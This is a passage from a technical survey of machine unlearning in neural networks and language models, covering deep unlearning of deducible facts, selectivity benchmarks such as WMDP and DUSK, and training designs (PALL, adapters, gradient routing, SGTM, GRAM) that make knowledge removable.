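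In this example, the model must also forget either the marriage or who Wyatt's father is. Wu and colleagues define a minimal set as a group of facts, all of them needed, whose removal blocks every deduction of the target fact. One target can have several minimal sets, and logic doesn't determine which one a developer should remove. For more than half of the facts in their dataset, a search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets.

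The dataset describes 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules of inference. Wu and colleagues trained four language models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on it, then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. Deeply unlearning a single fact could require removing more than ten facts.

They measured recall, the share of a minimal set that the model forgot, using the set it had come closest to forgetting entirely. They also measured accuracy, the share of all other facts that it kept. None of the four unlearning methods reached 0.8 on both. When gradient ascent reached a recall of at least 0.8, it kept between 62% and 77% of the other facts, depending on the model. Even in the best of these results, the model lost about 160 facts to forget one. The models forgot family relationships more often than birthplaces or jobs, presumably because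 the relationships resembled the target.

A recall of 0.8 isn't enough, because the target still follows from the remaining facts until the model has forgotten every fact in at least one minimal set. However, the experiment gave the methods only the target fact, without the rules or the supporting facts. It shows that forgetting one fact doesn't reliably make a model forget the facts that imply it. A method that was given the supporting facts to remove might do better.

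Real facts rarely follow from one another so neatly. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. From a database built largely from Wikipedia, they chose 200 facts that each model had learned. After unlearning, they asked each model about related facts and passed those it still affirmed to another language model, which rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they supported the unlearned fact. For example, one model no longer answered confidently that B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still associated the firm with Brookfield Office Properties, and still identified that company as the building's owner. Together, these links make the unlearned fact a good guess, but not a certainty.

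Their effectiveness score is the relative fall in this rating, so 1 means complete forgetting and 0 means none. In most of the 40 settings, the score was at least 20% lower when the test allowed for related facts than when it covered the target alone, and in more than half it was over 30% lower. Some of these percentages describe very small changes. One method's score fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007, so the model had forgotten almost nothing by either measure. Strong forgetting also usually damaged nearby facts. Among the settings that left at least 80% of the model's answers about nearby facts unchanged, the best score was 0.585.

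### Choosing which supporting facts to remove

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to find the facts from which a model could infer the one being removed, and to remove as few of them as possible. Their example is Ron and Ginny Weasley, siblings in the Harry Potter novels. A model can infer the relationship from their shared father or mother, so it must also forget at least one fact about each parent.

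Their method, DUMIC, searches the model for chains of facts that lead to the target, discards those that don't support it, and arranges the rest as a network. It then chooses the set of facts $C$ that breaks every chain at the lowest total cost,

$$\min_C\sum_{t\in C}u(t),$$

where $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$. If the model were 90% sure that Arthur is Ron's father and 60% sure that he is Ginny's, it would be cheaper to remove Ginny's father. The cost reflects the model's confidence, so a fact that is valuable to users can still be cheap to remove.

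They tested models with 27 and 31 billion parameters on 100 facts from the seven novels, choosing facts with many supporting chains. The table shows results for one unlearning method, negative preference optimisation, which lowers the probability of the forgotten text relative to the original model and, in this version, also trains on retained facts. A forgetting score of 1 means the model now gets at least one fact wrong in every supporting chain. The other score is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same.

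| Facts removed | Number of facts | Qwen3.5-27B: forgetting | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby facts | Gemma4-31B: forgetting | Gemma4-31B: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 236 or 232 | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 616 or 639 | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |

The smallest cut removed about 1.3 extra facts per target, whereas removing every supporting fact meant removing more than five. Some methods did far worse with the larger set. When gradient ascent was used to remove it from Gemma, the model's scores on nearby facts and on a separate reasoning test fell to zero.

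About half of the cut's benefit on Qwen came from having more training examples. When Wang and colleagues increased the targets-only set to 236 examples, the forgetting score rose from 0.555 to 0.716. Choosing supporting facts accounts for the rest of the rise to 0.883. The scores for nearby facts exclude the more than 130 supporting facts that the method removed on purpose.

The approach works less well as requests accumulate. On Qwen, the average forgetting score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. The later targets had fewer chains to find, and the search may have missed more of them.

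Some requests don't require deep unlearning. A model retrained without one sentence about Wyatt would still learn about the marriage and who the father is from other sentences, just as a vision model can still learn about surface normals from a depth map. That may be acceptable if someone wants a particular record removed. But if the relationship itself must stay secret, the developer has to remove facts about other people, who may not have asked for that.

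### Documents that mix what should go and what should stay

Knowledge can survive through deduction, but also because the same fact appears in several documents, only one of which must be removed. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the *DUSK* benchmark for this case. They invented 120 professors and described them in five documents, each in a different style, such as an interview or a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document has another 12 who appear nowhere else. When a developer removes one document, the model should forget the 12 professors found only there and keep the 60 found in all five.

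This case resembles Anna's photograph more than the family facts do, because one training item contains both what must be removed and what should stay. The data are also small enough to retrain a model without the unwanted part and use it as a proper reference. Jeung and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on all five documents, retrained it on four, and tested nine unlearning methods. The table shows, in per cent, how closely the answers of several models matched the correct ones. The last column gives the average score on six tests of general ability.

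| Model | Only in the forgotten document | Shared by all documents | Only in the other documents | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent with retained data | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
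| RMU (pushes internal features towards a random direction) | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vector (subtracts the weight changes caused by learning the document) | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |

Retraining separates the knowledge to be removed from the shared knowledge almost perfectly, so the shared facts don't have to be lost. Gradient ascent removed the most knowledge overall, but that included nearly half of the shared knowledge. Adding training on the other four documents helped only partly, although they contained every shared fact. Testing only general ability would have missed most of this damage.

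Jeung and colleagues stopped each method after the first pass in which its score on the other documents fell below 70, to compare the methods at similar levels of usefulness. This made some loss of knowledge from those documents inevitable, so the experiment could not show that any method spared it. The comparison with shared facts is more informative. Relative to retraining, eight of the nine methods lost more shared knowledge than knowledge found only in the other documents, which suggests that appearing in the forgotten document made a fact more vulnerable.

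How a model learned its facts also affects whether a developer can remove them separately. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) taught models the same facts in different ways and then applied the same unlearning methods. They used an extended version of the family dataset and a set of questions about invented authors.

Models that had learned each fact from several paraphrases were at least as easy to edit as models that hadn't in 44 of 48 comparisons. In half of these comparisons, a model also scored higher if it knew the retained facts better at the start, and the models trained on paraphrases generally did. Still, learning a fact more thoroughly didn't make it harder to remove. This may be because varied wording ties the model's knowledge less closely to any one sentence.

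Mixing facts in a passage had the opposite effect. When each passage told one person's whole life and the developer tried to remove scattered facts, forgotten and retained knowledge faded at almost the same rate. On a scale where 0.5 means equal rates and higher is better, most results were close to 0.5. Two changes helped:

- **Removing whole people.** Choosing all the facts about 12 people, instead of a similar number of scattered facts, raised the scores by 0.02 to 0.13.
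- **Separating the sentences.** Giving each fact its own sentence within a passage raised them by 0.09 to 0.14, even though the facts to remove were still scattered.

Both changes reduce the overlap between what must be removed and what should be kept. They are less useful when a request is unexpected. One public figure may want family details removed from a biography and professional achievements kept, while another may want the reverse, and a developer can't know this during training. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri also taught these facts to models that had already completed their general training, so facts learned from web pages during that earlier training may behave differently.

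### Abilities with harmful and useful uses

The boundaries of an ability are even less clear than those of a fact. A developer may want a model to be unable to help with biological weapons but still able to help a medical student, and both uses draw on microbiology. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) argues that a model may rebuild a harmful ability from harmless knowledge it has kept. This resembles deducing a forgotten fact, except that nobody has a complete list of the knowledge involved or the ways to combine it. Removing all of that knowledge would also remove the useful abilities. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly argues that removing all high school chemistry to prevent misuse would probably remove too much.

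Barez and colleagues therefore consider unlearning more promising for privacy, where a developer can identify the data to remove. Their argument doesn't establish how much useful knowledge a model must lose under a given method, so experiments are needed to determine that.

Most experiments use WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A model that has lost this knowledge should score about 25%, the rate for guessing. Researchers usually use MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, to check for damage to the model's other knowledge.

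The texts that developers use to unlearn an ability don't cover all of it either. *SHRED* (2026) looked for distinctive words from the correct WMDP answers in the texts supplied for unlearning. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the computer security questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A model could therefore answer many of the questions from knowledge it acquired elsewhere.

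MMLU is also a weak test of selectivity, because few of its questions are close to the hazardous material. Diamant and colleagues wrote 100 safe questions each in biology and computer security, using a language model to keep them close to WMDP in subject and style. The table gives some of their biology results as percentages of correct answers.

| Model and method | Hazardous questions | MMLU | School and college biology | Nearby safe questions |
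|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | 60.1 | 74.7 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 53.9 | 66.3 | 48 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 53.8 | 62.1 | 38 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 28 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 67 |

RMU lowered Zephyr's accuracy by 51 points on the nearby questions, but by only three points on school and college biology and about one point on MMLU, so MMLU alone makes RMU seem more selective than it was. SimNPO, a simpler form of negative preference optimisation, kept more of the nearby knowledge but also much more of the hazardous knowledge. In biology, every method that brought accuracy on the hazardous questions below 34% left accuracy on the nearby questions below 50%.

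These figures may exaggerate the loss of knowledge. The safe questions are worded like the hazardous ones, so a model may have become bad at answering questions with that wording without losing the underlying biology. The original models' near-perfect scores also suggest that the questions were easier than the college exam. A human expert checked the computer security questions, but nobody with comparable expertise checked the biology ones.

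*RippleBench* (2025) uses more than 350,000 questions ordered by distance in meaning from WMDP's biology topics. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as the topics became more distant, while two other methods caused steep losses at every distance. *PreUnlearn* (2026) also found that damage declined with distance. The damage varied by a factor of 2.15 among 100 forget sets removed with the same method, so the result of one request may not predict the result of another.

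*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) found that even when hazardous biology was moved into removable parts of a model, most of the loss in MMLU score came from related subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the benchmark's questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the loss. On one model, RMU lowered scores on those subjects to almost the same level.

A small drop in MMLU doesn't show that an unlearning method spared nearby safe knowledge. In the experiments of Diamant and colleagues, removing computer security knowledge from Zephyr with RMU lowered MMLU by only about one point, but accuracy on nearby safe questions fell from 96% to 46%. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered the same model's accuracy on hazardous computer security questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell by less than one point. This method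 may be better than RMU, but the MMLU result can't show that. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower hazardous accuracy than RMU and slightly higher MMLU scores, though still below those of the original models.

Another approach is to avoid damage instead of repairing it. The method in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* changes a weight only when the gradients for forgetting and retention have the same sign. In a later discussion, its developer described a refined technique that lowered WMDP accuracy from 40% to 28% and barely increased the error on general web text, though that text is far from specialist biology. The developer eventually wants to remove tendencies such as deceptiveness, which may be harder than facts to separate from a model's general abilities.

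Better tests can recover part of the grid. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) treats biology, computer security and chemistry as separate targets, each with its own test questions, like the task columns of a multi-task model. But each column still mixes useful and dangerous knowledge. *RA²* (2026) puts a hazardous question before a harmless one and scores only the harmless answer. This checks whether unlearning disrupts a permitted ability when the same input also contains a hazardous question, which separate tests would miss.

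*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method in which the developer lists what the model should keep and removes everything else, so nobody has to list every harmful subject. The paper reports that the chosen abilities stayed at least as good as before. The method could suit a model with a narrow job, such as answering questions about medicine. For a general assistant, the developer would need a nearly complete list of useful abilities. A developer who keeps medicine would also still have to specify which hazardous parts of it to exclude.

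## Training a model so that parts can be removed

A developer can keep tasks or subjects apart during training and later remove one by deleting the parameters set aside for it. The separation can be complete, with one model per task, or partial, with a single network and rules about which data can change which of its parameters.

### Separate models and separate weights

Suppose the gym trains one model for identification and another for action recognition. It can remove Anna's name by retraining the first model without her photograph, which leaves the second model unchanged. If the gym gives up face recognition, it deletes the first model. Both removals are exact because the models share nothing. For the same reason, neither task can benefit from the other's labels, and the gym has to store and run two networks.

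Some continual learning methods fit several tasks, learned one after another, into one network. PackNet, from 2018, trains a network on one task, keeps only the largest weights and freezes them, so that later tasks can use them but not change them. Winning subnetworks (WSN), from 2022, learns which frozen weights to use for each task. Both methods store a mask for each task that lists the weights it uses. Deleting a task's mask leaves the weights in place, so it does not remove what the network learned from that task.

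Özdenizci, Rueckert and Legenstein (2025), in *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning*, added a way to delete the weights too. Their method, PALL, trains a new task with the update

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla\ell\odot(1-M),$$

where $M$ is 1 for every weight that an earlier task has claimed and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Only unclaimed weights can change, though the new task can also use claimed ones. At the end, the task keeps a fixed share of each layer's weights, such as 10%, and PALL resets all unclaimed weights to random values in case they hold traces of the task. It also saves some training images and the network's outputs for them.

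To remove a task, PALL resets the weights it trained on that task. If later tasks also use some of these weights, PALL retrains those shared weights on the later tasks' saved images. In the experiments, the retrained weights made up only 1% to 4% of the network.

The table compares PALL with separate models on three image collections, each divided into tasks with their own classes. Accuracy is the average on the remaining tasks after three removals, and memory is the maximum, with every task in place.

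| | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | TinyImageNet, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, separate models (%) | 95.2 | 73.2 | 61.7 |
| Accuracy, PALL (%) | 94.3 | 72.4 | 62.1 |
| Memory, separate models (MB) | 213 | 813 | 413 |
| Memory, PALL (MB) | 49 | 107 | 34 |

PALL performed within a percentage point of separate models, or slightly better, while using between a twelfth and a quarter of the memory. The memory figures exclude the saved images, 500 or 1,000 in total. A company that keeps these images to honour deletion requests is still storing some people's data.

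Sharing weights between tasks helped most when each task had very little capacity. With TinyImageNet split into 100 tasks, PALL scored 86.1%, compared with 83.8% for a version without sharing. But the losses from removing tasks accumulated, and after 50 of the 100 were removed, PALL's best setting scored 81.4%, while separate models stayed at about 87%.

### What a reset can leave behind

Özdenizci and colleagues describe PALL's removal as exact. That holds for the most recent task, because no other task has used its weights, but it is doubtful for earlier tasks.

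Suppose training on the first task sets a weight $a$ to 3. The second task requires $a+b=5$, so training on it reuses $a$ and learns $b=2$. To delete the first task, PALL resets $a$, keeps $b$, and retrains $a$ so that $a+2=5$, which restores $a=3$. A network that had never learned the first task might have divided the 5 differently, so $b$ still depends on the deleted data, although no deleted example ever updated it.

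A real network has many more ways to fit the second task, and Özdenizci and colleagues found that the retrained weights did differ from their old values, on average by about 0.002 on the two CIFAR collections and 0.021 on TinyImageNet. But a difference in the borrowed weights doesn't show that the later task's own weights are free of the first task's influence. The saved outputs may also carry that influence, since the network produced them while it was still using the deleted weights.

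PALL also removes only whole tasks. To meet Anna's request, the gym would have to reset all the weights trained for identification and retrain them on the other members' names. Each task in the experiments had its own images, so no experiment tested forgetting a photograph for one task while keeping it for another.

### Adapters on a frozen backbone

Tasks can share more if they use one backbone and each has its own small adapter. Huang and colleagues decided against this, partly because adapters need a lot of resources when there are many tasks. They also worried about what remains in the backbone, but that depends on the order of training. If the developer trains the backbone without a task's labels, freezes it and only then trains that task's adapter, deleting the adapter removes everything the model learned from those labels.

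In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on language models. They trained a general model of 800 million parameters, froze it, and added a low-rank adapter for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. For comparison, they trained five separate models from scratch, one on general text alone and four on general text plus one subject each. The adapters gave about the same results with a fifth of the training compute.

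The test favoured adapters, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge, because the text for all four subjects combined was only 1% the size of the general data. Low-rank adapters may lack the capacity to learn from much larger amounts. The adapters also interfered with one another. When all four were active, the model did worse on every subject than with only the virology adapter active.

This arrangement would suit Anna's request well. The gym could train the backbone on action labels, freeze it, and then train an identification adapter and head on members' names. To forget Anna's name, it would retrain only the adapter and head without that label. The removal would be exact and would not affect action recognition. However, identification could use features learned from action labels, but training on names could never improve the backbone. Those features may also not be good enough for identification.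 Identification from the features of Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier was correct only about a third of the time.

### Sending gradients to chosen parameters

Gradient routing lets all the data train one network together, but controls which examples update which parameters. In ordinary training, the error on an example passes backwards through the network, and each parameter changes according to its share of the blame. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, put a weight $\alpha$ on each connection along the way. The signal that reaches a unit $v$ is then

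$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v},$$

where the sum covers the units $u$ that use $v$'s output. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training, and an $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the signal. The developer can choose different weights for each example or even each word. The network's predictions during training use all its units as usual.

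To make a subject removable, Cloud and colleagues add new units to some layers, train the network while sending the subject's updates mainly to those units, and then delete them. A short period of further training repairs the damage. In one experiment, they routed the updates from 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a chosen region of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the region raised the model's loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages, so the removal wasn't selective at first. After 32 training steps on ordinary pages, and an attempt to restore the lost knowledge with two virology texts, the increases were 0.18 on virology texts and 0.03 on ordinary pages.

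The routed region also learns related material that nobody labelled. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one internal dimension, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this absorption. Once the region contains useful features for a subject, the network uses them on similar unlabelled text, so it is less likely to learn the same features elsewhere. Absorption helps when labels are incomplete, but it could be harmful when a neighbouring subject must stay, because deleting the region might remove part of that subject too.

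### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changes where the blocking happens. In a tiny network where $h=w_1x$ and the output is $w_2h$, blocking the gradient at $h$ stops $w_1$ from learning but lets $w_2$ change. It also cuts off any earlier layer whose gradient passes through $h$. The paper's method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), calculates all the gradients normally and then discards those for protected parameters. This can protect both $w_1$ and $w_2$ while keeping the gradients for other parameters correct.

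To make biology removable from a model trained on English Wikipedia, they reserved a small part of each layer for it: one of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different words, and 64 of 4,096 other hidden units. Training treated the articles in three ways:

- **Biology articles** passed through the whole network but updated only the reserved part.
- **A random tenth of the other articles** passed through the network with the reserved part switched off, so that the rest learned to work without it.
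- **All remaining articles** used and updated everything, as in ordinary training.

Setting the reserved parameters to zero after training removed biology, but the removal isn't exact, even if every label is correct. As in PALL, the data to be removed can still affect the other parameters indirectly, even though its direct updates to them are blocked. Most articles pass through both sets of parameters, so what the general parameters learn from them depends on what the reserved ones have already learned from biology.

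Shilov and colleagues express the results as a compute penalty. If an ordinary model would have needed only 15% of its training compute to reach the same loss on a subject, the penalty is 85%. The table compares a 254-million-parameter model trained with SGTM to two models trained on filtered data. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

| Subject | Biology articles left out | Related articles left out too | SGTM, after removal |
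|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Leaving out only the biology articles led to a 7% penalty on related subjects. Roughly this much would remain even with perfect separation, because learning biology also helps the model with those subjects. SGTM's penalty was much higher, at 38%. Some of the difference may arise because SGTM also tends to move the biology within medical and chemical articles into the reserved part. The negative figures arise because the filtered models used the freed compute to train on more general text.

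SGTM's removal was hard to reverse. With further training on biology, the model took 350 steps to regain an ordinary model's performance, the same as the more strictly filtered model. A model that had biology removed with RMU after training took only 50. SGTM also worked when some labels were missing. In a separate test on English and Spanish stories, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words), had no label. After removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on fewer than a million Spanish tokens.

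### What the reserved part fails to learn

A developer who wants to be able to remove biology presumably also wants the model to perform well on it until then. SGTM did poorly on this, with a compute penalty on biology of 85% even before removal, because the biology articles could train only a very small part of the network. A gym would have a similar problem with an identification system that made deletion easy but often failed to recognise members.

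A looser version enlarged the reserved part to 256 hidden units and let biology articles also update the word representations and one group of shared weights in each layer. The penalty on biology fell to 30% before removal and was still 88% afterwards. General knowledge declined only slightly. The extra sharing made the model better at biology before removal, but it also left more biology knowledge in the model afterwards.

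Roland and colleagues accept a similar compromise in GRAM, which builds several removable modules in one training run. Each layer has a large core $E_1$, which is always on, and a small module for each special subject. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}}=E_1(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_{i>1}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the developer has switched module $i$ on and 0 otherwise. Text about a subject always updates its own module, and it also updates the shared parameters with a set probability, which was 0.5 for the four subjects mentioned earlier. The core therefore learns directly from text that the developer may later want to remove. Switching a module off approximates a model that never saw the subject, but only approximately.

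The approximation was close in practice. In a small test on children's stories, GRAM's loss on the topics it kept matched that of an ordinary model 95% of the way through training. The figure for separately trained models was 96%. GRAM's results for the four subjects were also close to those of separate training in models of up to 5 billion parameters, though each result above 800 million parameters comes from a single run.

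Unlike adapters, GRAM's modules could be combined without losing performance, so four modules gave 16 possible combinations from one training run. GRAM also removed subjects more thoroughly when half the training text had no labels. It performed on removed subjects like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, whereas models with adapters or filtered data performed like one 85% of the way through. Adapters and filtering had to treat unlabelled text as general, so the general model learned the special subjects from it.

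### A controlled test of entanglement

Researchers have long suspected that unlearning damages retained knowledge because the model stores it together with the knowledge being removed. Earlier experiments varied the data or the unlearning method, which can affect the damage for reasons other than shared storage. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) kept both the same and varied the model.

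Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM only to create the separation, and never deleted the part reserved for biology. They trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same Wikipedia articles. One had only ordinary training, and the others used SGTM for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. They then compared the models' internal representations of biology articles with those of other articles. On three measures, the two groups of representations moved further apart as the share of SGTM increased. The biggest change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fell roughly into two clusters.

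They then tried to unlearn biology from each model with three methods. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology, especially on words the model predicts confidently, while training on retained articles. Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on retained articles while pushing the parameters away from their original values. The third method was RMU. None of the methods used information about how the models had been trained.

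The models were compared at the point where each one's loss on biology had risen by 0.4. The table shows how much smaller the accompanying rise in loss on other articles was in the most separated models than in the ordinary one.

| Method | Retained subjects | Subjects close to biology |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times smaller | About 4 times smaller |
| WDR | About 1.3 times smaller, with overlapping errors | Same order, with overlapping errors |
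| RMU | About 4 times smaller | No clear order |

WGA gives the clearest evidence, since its results separated into the same two clusters as the representations. The fourfold reduction in RMU's damage to retained subjects is tiny in absolute terms, because RMU did only about a hundredth as much damage as WDR to begin with. The model with 20% SGTM also did about as well under RMU as the most separated models, which does not fit the pattern.

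The nearby subjects (medicine, chemistry and the environment) are a harder test because the unlearning methods did not train on them, so nothing protected them directly. Separation still helped under WGA. Wybitul and colleagues think the damage under RMU was too small to rank the models, and they don't conclude that separation made no difference.

They also caution that changing the training procedure may have changed more than entanglement. It almost certainly changed where biology knowledge is stored, because SGTM is designed to concentrate that knowledge in a few parameters, and knowledge in one place may be easier to remove even if its representations overlap with others. The models probably also differed in how much biology they had learned before unlearning, given the 85% penalty that Shilov and colleagues found before removal, so the same rise of 0.4 in the loss may not mean the same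 amount of forgetting. The error estimates come from repeating the unlearning five times on each model, so they do not measure how much retraining the six models would change the results.

Even so, the experiment is the most direct evidence that how a model is arranged internally affects collateral damage. But it concerns whole subjects in separate articles. No one has tested whether separation would help as much when one photograph carries both the label to forget and the label to keep.

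Separating clients' data within a model's representation can work against privacy. In a small study of image classifiers, *Subset-wise Sequential Machine Unlearning*, Bilgiç and Popescu divided CIFAR images among ten imaginary clients and trained a network with one head to name the object and another to name the client. To make a client's influence easier to remove, they added a loss that pulled each client's images together in the backbone's representation and pushed different clients' images apart. But this also trained the backbone to encode which client each image belonged to, and the client head became about 99% accurate.

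After Bilgiç and Popescu unlearned one client, the head still recognised 27% of that client's images. One more pass of training on retained data raised this to 42%. In response, they deleted the head's output for that client, which does not itself change the backbone.

### Choosing the boundaries in advance

All these methods require the developer to decide before training starts what might later have to be removed. The task subspaces of Huang and colleagues apply only to a correction added to a finished model, so they can't change where the original weights hold the information. If someone asks to remove a subject that has no module, the developer must use ordinary unlearning or retrain the model.

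The boundaries between modules must also match the removal requests. Few developers could maintain a separate module for every member of a gym. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 in the test on children's stories, the model still learned the topics well, but removal became slightly less complete. A gym could instead train one identification module for each group of, say, 100 members, and retrain that module when one of them withdraws, as in SISA. But each module would then have only 100 people's photographs from which to learn how faces differ.

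Separate parameters don't help when the knowledge overlaps. Cloud and colleagues note that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on it, and they expect gradient routing only to make this trade-off more efficient. Separating parameters also gives up some of the sharing that developers build multi-task models for, even if no one ever asks for a removal.

Even a well-placed barrier helps only with requests that someone anticipated. If the gym trains its backbone on action labels and keeps names in an adapter, it can grant Anna's request exactly and with little computation. This design does not help Ben, who wants to withdraw from action recognition but stay in identification, because his action label helped train the backbone that everything else depends on.
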